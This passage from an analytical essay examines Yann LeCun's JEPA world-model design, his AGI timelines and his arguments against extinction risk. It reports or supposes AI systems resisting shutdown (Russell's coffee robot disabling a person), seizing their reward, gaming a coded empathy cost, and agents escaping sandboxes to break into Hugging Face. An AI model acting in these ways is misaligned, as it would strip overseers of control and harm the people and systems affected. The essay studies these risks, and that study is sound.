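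This is a reasonable account of why AI learned mathematics before housework, but LeCun gave it after the progress had begun. His remark about pure LLMs is fairer, because he had always said that reasoning needs search, and the strongest mathematical systems do try many approaches and discard most of them. But this hardly counts as the "major redesign" he demanded, since a token-predicting model still proposes the steps.

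### How JEPA learns

LeCun set out his alternative in a June 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The proposed system centres on a world model, which predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. The system also has a perception module, a short-term memory, a cost module that scores how bad a state is, an actor that proposes actions, and a configurator that sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

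The design he favours for the world model is JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture. Let x be what a robot's camera shows now, a the robot's action, and y what the camera shows afterwards. Training then goes as follows:

1. An encoder turns x into a representation, Enc(x), which is a list of numbers that keeps some details and drops others.
2. The encoder does the same for y, giving Enc(y).
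3. A predictor takes Enc(x) and the action, and estimates the second representation: Pred(Enc(x), a).
4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between this estimate and Enc(y).

A generative model would instead have to predict every pixel of y. LeCun compares his approach to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without using the positions of individual molecules. An encoder can likewise ignore the leaves on a tree if they don't help predict anything.

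This freedom creates a problem that LeCun calls collapse. If the encoder produces the same list of numbers, c, for every image, the predictor can output c every time. The error is then zero even though the model has learned nothing.

In the early 1990s LeCun and his colleagues ran into this problem while training a network to verify signatures. The network had to fit each signature into 80 bytes on the magnetic strip of a credit card. They showed it pairs of different signatures and trained it to push their representations apart. LeCun now advises against such contrastive methods, because long lists of numbers can differ in so many ways that the network would need an enormous number of pairs.

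He prefers regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training error. One version, VICReg, penalises the encoder if any number in the list stays nearly constant across different images, or if two numbers carry the same information. A collapsed encoder incurs the first penalty. A newer version, SIGReg, pushes the representations of the whole dataset towards a cloud that spreads equally in all directions (an isotropic Gaussian distribution). If every image has the same representation, the cloud is a single point and the penalty is large. LeWorldModel, a small world model that LeCun presented at Brown in April 2026, uses SIGReg. V-JEPA 2, his main example for video, avoids collapse through distillation instead, in which the encoder learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself.

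### Planning as a search

A trained world model lets a machine predict the results of its actions before it performs them. Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup to a shelf and a glass is in the way. The system encodes the camera image, proposes a sequence of movements, and applies the predictor once for each movement to estimate where everything will end up. It then scores the sequence by adding a task cost, which measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal, and a guardrail cost, which penalises dangerous states anywhere along the way.

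Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct route has a task cost of 0.1 and a guardrail cost of 5, because it knocks over the glass. A detour has a task cost of 0.2, staying still has a task cost of 3, and neither has a guardrail cost. The totals are 5.1 for the direct route, 0.2 for the detour and 3 for staying still, so the system chooses the detour. It performs the first movement, looks again and repeats the search. Engineers call this model predictive control, and LeCun points out that it goes back to the 1960s and that NASA uses it to compute rocket paths. He wants to add a world model that the machine has learned for itself.

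LeCun thinks agents built on LLMs lack this search, but errors can accumulate in his own planner as they can in those agents. To plan ten movements ahead, it predicts each state from the previous predicted one. One of his slides describes the world model as working "auto-regressively in representation space". The usual remedy is to observe the actual state after every movement, which an LLM agent can also do.

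LeCun also proposes planning at several levels. In his example of travelling from his office at NYU to Paris, the top level plans only to get to the airport and take a flight. A lower level works out how to find a taxi, and the lowest controls the muscles. Higher levels predict less detail over a longer time. But in the 2022 podcast he said he had no idea how to get machines to learn such hierarchies of action, and at MIT in 2023 he still listed training one on "toy planning problems" as work in progress.

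### Results and rivals

V-JEPA 2 is the best test of these ideas so far. It learned from a million hours of unlabeled video, about 60 times the waking hours of a four-year-old. Assran and colleagues (2025) then trained a predictor that takes actions into account, using less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The resulting system controlled arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the data. Given pictures of the goal, it picked up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else in 65% to 80% of attempts.

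Sixty-two hours is impressively little, which supports LeCun's view that watching can replace much of the practice. But the tasks were far simpler than clearing a table.

LeCun argues that his rivals' generative models "simply do not work" on data such as video. He has a point about models that must give a single answer and minimise their average error. If a ball may roll left or right, such a model will predict a blur between the two. But modern video generators avoid the blur by sampling one possible future instead of averaging them all. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene frame by frame as the user moves through it and keeps it consistent for several minutes. Such a model does predict the consequences of actions, although it uses much of its computation on details that a planner doesn't need. When Assran and colleagues, who developed V-JEPA 2, planned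 with a generative video model from Nvidia, choosing each action took four minutes, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. This supports the claim that generative models are less efficient for planning, but it doesn't show that they can't work.

Robot models built on LLMs are a more serious challenge. They now lead Playground's rankings, and Google DeepMind's robot achieved its 96% on a working production line. A system can therefore do useful physical work without the architecture that LeCun considers necessary, though nobody has run V-JEPA 2 on the same tasks, so it isn't clear which approach is better. LeCun was more measured in conversation with Manyika, where he said that cutting video into tokens "doesn't work that well".

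AMI Labs, with its billion dollars, now has to show that LeCun's alternative works better. LeCun said at Brown that the company's agents already plan with world models and that it aims to become "the main provider of intelligent systems". The robot results he showed came from research models such as V-JEPA 2, built at Meta. The complete architecture from his 2022 paper appeared under the heading "Long-term vision".

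## What the slide implies about AGI timelines and extinction risk

If LeCun's complete architecture is still a long-term vision, then by his reasoning so is human-level AI, since he thinks larger LLMs will never learn fast enough or plan well enough. In his conversation with Manyika, he said reaching human-level AI would take "a few conceptual breakthroughs".

LeCun has never given a narrow date for human-level AI. In 2023 he told his MIT audience it would take "years to decades". Brown University reported that in his lecture there he said that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path, but would not yet have reached human-level AI. That puts it after April 2031 even if everything goes well. But he told Manyika there was "no question in my mind" that machines would one day be as intelligent as people in all domains.

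At Brown, LeCun argued for caution because AI had proved harder than people expected for 70 years. Recently, though, progress has been faster than many expected. In October, the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that forecasters with excellent records on world events had greatly underestimated progress, AI experts had somewhat underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Eighteen months is a short period compared with 70 years, but LeCun's own predictions about mathematics and text-only models also underestimated progress.

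### Which AGI?

Whether AGI is near also depends on what the word means. LeCun rejects the term because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, uses chess as an example. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but he plays badly compared with a good chess program, and such programs are not especially hard to write. On this view, people seem general to themselves only because they can't see their own blind spots.

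Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that a brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both sides may be right. Most of those problems are random puzzles that nobody would want solved, and an AI that matched people only on the useful problems would still transform the economy.

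The paper's proposed replacement for AGI is an AI that can learn to outdo people at any important task they do, and can also do things people can't. This is a more ambitious goal than AGI as most people understand it. Dropping the term "AGI" is therefore no reason to expect such machines later or to fear them less.

More usefully, the paper divides definitions of AGI into those about doing tasks and those about learning to do them. LeCun's slide is mainly about learning. OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is about doing, so a system that learns slowly could in principle satisfy it. Definitions also differ over whether physical tasks count. If AGI means matching people at nearly all mental tasks, it could arrive while robots still struggle to load a dishwasher.

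This explains how two experts can look at the same systems and disagree about whether AGI is decades away or already here. In an exchange with LeCun in July 2026, Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at NYU, said that AI had already passed a common-sense notion of AGI. Wilson's view is easier to defend for exams and programming than for whole jobs, but showing how many examples a machine needed in training can't refute it.

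### Slow learners that do the work

A developer can train a model once and copy it as often as it likes, but each person has to learn separately. Suppose, hypothetically, that a machine needs 20,000 hours of driving practice, 1,000 times the 20 hours a person needs. If the developer then installs the system in a million cars, the practice comes to 72 seconds per car. A million people would need 20 million hours in total.

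Slow learning makes the first copy of a system expensive to train, but it need not keep machines out of jobs that many people do in much the same way. It matters more where each job is different. A good family doctor or office manager relies on years of knowledge about particular people, which one big training run can't supply in advance. If machines remain bad at learning such things on the job, the weakness LeCun complains about could limit their use in a large part of the economy.

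The missing learning methods might also come from AI. As LeCun told Manyika, a system can rate its own attempts when a computer can check them, and much of AI research allows such checks. For example, a laboratory can run a new training method and see whether the model reaches the same score with less data.

The forecasting group AI Futures Project thinks this process is well under way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a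 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, at least three years before LeCun thinks researchers might be sure of the right path.

The forecast depends on rough numbers. METR would not be surprised by a speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors. Faster research also doesn't guarantee a breakthrough. LeCun expects AI to remain a tool for scientists "for a long time", like a PhD student whose adviser chooses the topic. If human-like learning needs an idea that more experiments wouldn't produce, running them faster won't help much. But this autumn's mathematical proofs make it harder to assume that AI can't find ideas that experts have missed.

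In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but its effects to come more slowly. They think the pace of those effects depends mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their point about people and organisations is a better argument for a slow transition than the slide provides, because it would still apply if machines learned as quickly as children.

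Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, agrees with much of LeCun's criticism of current AI. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the field had to return to research because scaling alone would not be enough. Yet he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away. LeCun hopes, at best, to be confident of the route by about the early end of that range. Their ranges overlap, and accepting the slide's premise doesn't settle the date.

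On Sutskever's view, the copying argument also implies that if somebody found a way for machines to learn like people, the machines would gain more from it than a person does, since a developer might combine what thousands of copies had learned in different jobs. The weakness LeCun describes could become a large advantage soon after that method was discovered.

### The house cat

LeCun's most direct argument that AGI is too far off to worry about is in a May 2024 post on X. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, had just resigned and called the problem urgent. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* recounts LeCun's reply that nobody yet had even "a hint of a design" for a machine cleverer than a house cat, and that people would need one before working urgently on control. He said cats have a mental model of the physical world, lasting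 memory and some reasoning ability, and can plan.

Fortune (2023) quoted LeCun as saying that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, when nobody had invented one. Engineers can't test a machine that doesn't exist, and work on the wrong design may be wasted.

The history of the turbojet is less reassuring than LeCun suggests. Frank Whittle applied for a turbojet patent in January 1930, and the first jet aircraft flew nine years later. The Comet was the first jet airliner, and two of them broke up in the air in 1954 before investigators traced the fault to metal fatigue. Engineers could learn from those crashes because each one killed only the people on board, whereas people who fear extinction worry about a failure that leaves nobody to correct the design.

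The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, replied to arguments of this kind in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He pointed out that laws and international treaties take years to negotiate, and that nobody yet knows how to make superhuman AI safe. If preparation takes 15 years, a danger 20 years away is already a reason to start. LeCun's estimate of "years to decades" also allows for a much shorter wait.

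His own research also makes the cat remark hard to defend. By May 2024 he had been presenting a design for human-level AI for almost two years. If it works, machines would have the mental model and the ability to plan that he says they lack, and the slide would no longer be reassuring. He would then have to rely on his other arguments about extinction, which don't depend on how fast machines learn.

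### The wish to dominate

The oldest of those arguments is that intelligence doesn't create a desire for power. In a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate evolved in social animals, and that machines have no such evolutionary history. The Decoder's *'Apex species': Humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* reports a later version, in which LeCun said that the smartest people are not usually in charge.

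That is true of people, who differ fairly little in intelligence and depend on one another. It is less reassuring when applied across species, because gorillas are stronger than people and their survival still depends on human decisions. But LeCun is right that intelligence alone does not produce ambition, and the serious reply to him doesn't depend on the claim that it does.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made that reply in a Facebook exchange with LeCun, Bengio and others after the article appeared. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person who might switch it off, and a button that would disable the person first. If the reward is 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1%, leaving the person alone is worth 0.99 on average and pressing the button is worth 1. So a robot that maximises its reward will press the button, even though it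 has no fear of death or interest in power.

LeCun answered that only somebody "unbelievably stupid" would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. In Russell's example, a safeguard is easy to add. If the designers subtract anything more than 0.01 for disabling a person, the robot does better by leaving the button alone. LeCun also said designers could add more terms as they discovered new kinds of bad behaviour.

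This works for harms that somebody has thought of, provided the machine lets people correct it. Russell's example shows why a capable machine might not. Its current goal gives it a reason to prevent people from changing that goal, just as it gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. Bengio also worries that machines trained with rewards might do best by seizing control of the reward and then keeping people from taking it back. He still held this view in October 2025, when *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported his warning about machines with "preservation goals" of their own.

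### Guardrails, gradual progress and defenders

LeCun's main technical answer is the guardrail cost in his own design, which makes the planner avoid dangerous states. This gives the design an advantage over an LLM, because the guardrails apply whenever the machine plans and don't depend on safe behavior learned in training. He has used this to argue against LLMs, which he has called impossible to control. He was less critical of them in Seoul this October. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports for the Korean outlet iNews24 that he said developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers.

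The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examined the design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). In LeCun's 2022 paper, the machine has some built-in cost functions, which its designers fix in advance, and a second component that learns to predict their output. LeCun suggested that the built-in functions could include something like empathy. Byrnes objected that nobody knows how to write such a function in code. A programmer might reward the machine when people nearby look happy, but a powerful planner would then search for the easiest way to produce happy-looking faces, which might involve drugs or force.

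A guardrail against deceiving people is much harder to build than one against knocking over a glass, because a camera can detect a broken glass but there is no such simple test for deception. The guardrails also depend on the world model, since the planner can avoid a bad outcome only if the model predicts it. LeCun may be able to solve these problems, but he treats obedience as a property his machines will have when it is still a research goal.

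He also expects progress to be gradual. In the same Seoul appearance he said that AI advances step by step in many fields, so a machine with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. He told Manyika that no small team working in secret would solve the problem, since it needs the whole scientific community. Gradual progress would help by giving people smaller failures to learn from. But this year's sudden jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows that a particular ability can arrive faster than any regulator could respond. A company with thousands of AI researchers might also need the wider community less than LeCun supposes.

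In the 2019 exchange, he added that people could build a second machine solely to stop a dangerous one. He argued that the second machine would win because specialised machines beat general ones with similar computing power. This may be true when two programs compete directly, but an attacker can choose the time and the method, and may need only one undefended target. The defenders also have to notice the attack and have a suitable, trustworthy AI ready.

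### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without a person directing the attack. The incident tested LeCun's confidence in AI designers. Three years earlier, as Fortune (2023) reported, he had called it "preposterous" that people might accidentally create a superintelligence that escaped their control. He said people were "not stupid enough" to give great power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running software safely.

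He told Forlini in October that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. In Seoul, he again said that better system design and safety engineering could control such risks, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026).

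His diagnosis may well be correct. A machine could have carried out the break-in without wanting power, and a better sandbox might have stopped it. But a machine that causes harm while doing what it was asked closely resembles Russell's coffee robot. If the laboratories building the most capable systems do not understand security, they are also poorly suited to design guardrails that must never fail. Bengio drew the opposite lesson from this year's events. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he describes autonomous agents as the central threat and asks for controls like those on nuclear arms.

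The incident shows that the comparison with a house cat is a poor guide to danger, since a cat couldn't have done the same thing. But it was far less serious than extinction, and it doesn't show that an AI could take over the world. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the newest models can take over even a well-protected simulated company network on their own when it has no active defenders.

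LeCun said at Brown, three months before the intrusion, that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without this ability "might be dangerous". On the slide, he cites poor planning as a sign of how far machines have to go, but it could also make an accident more likely when an agent has access to the internet.
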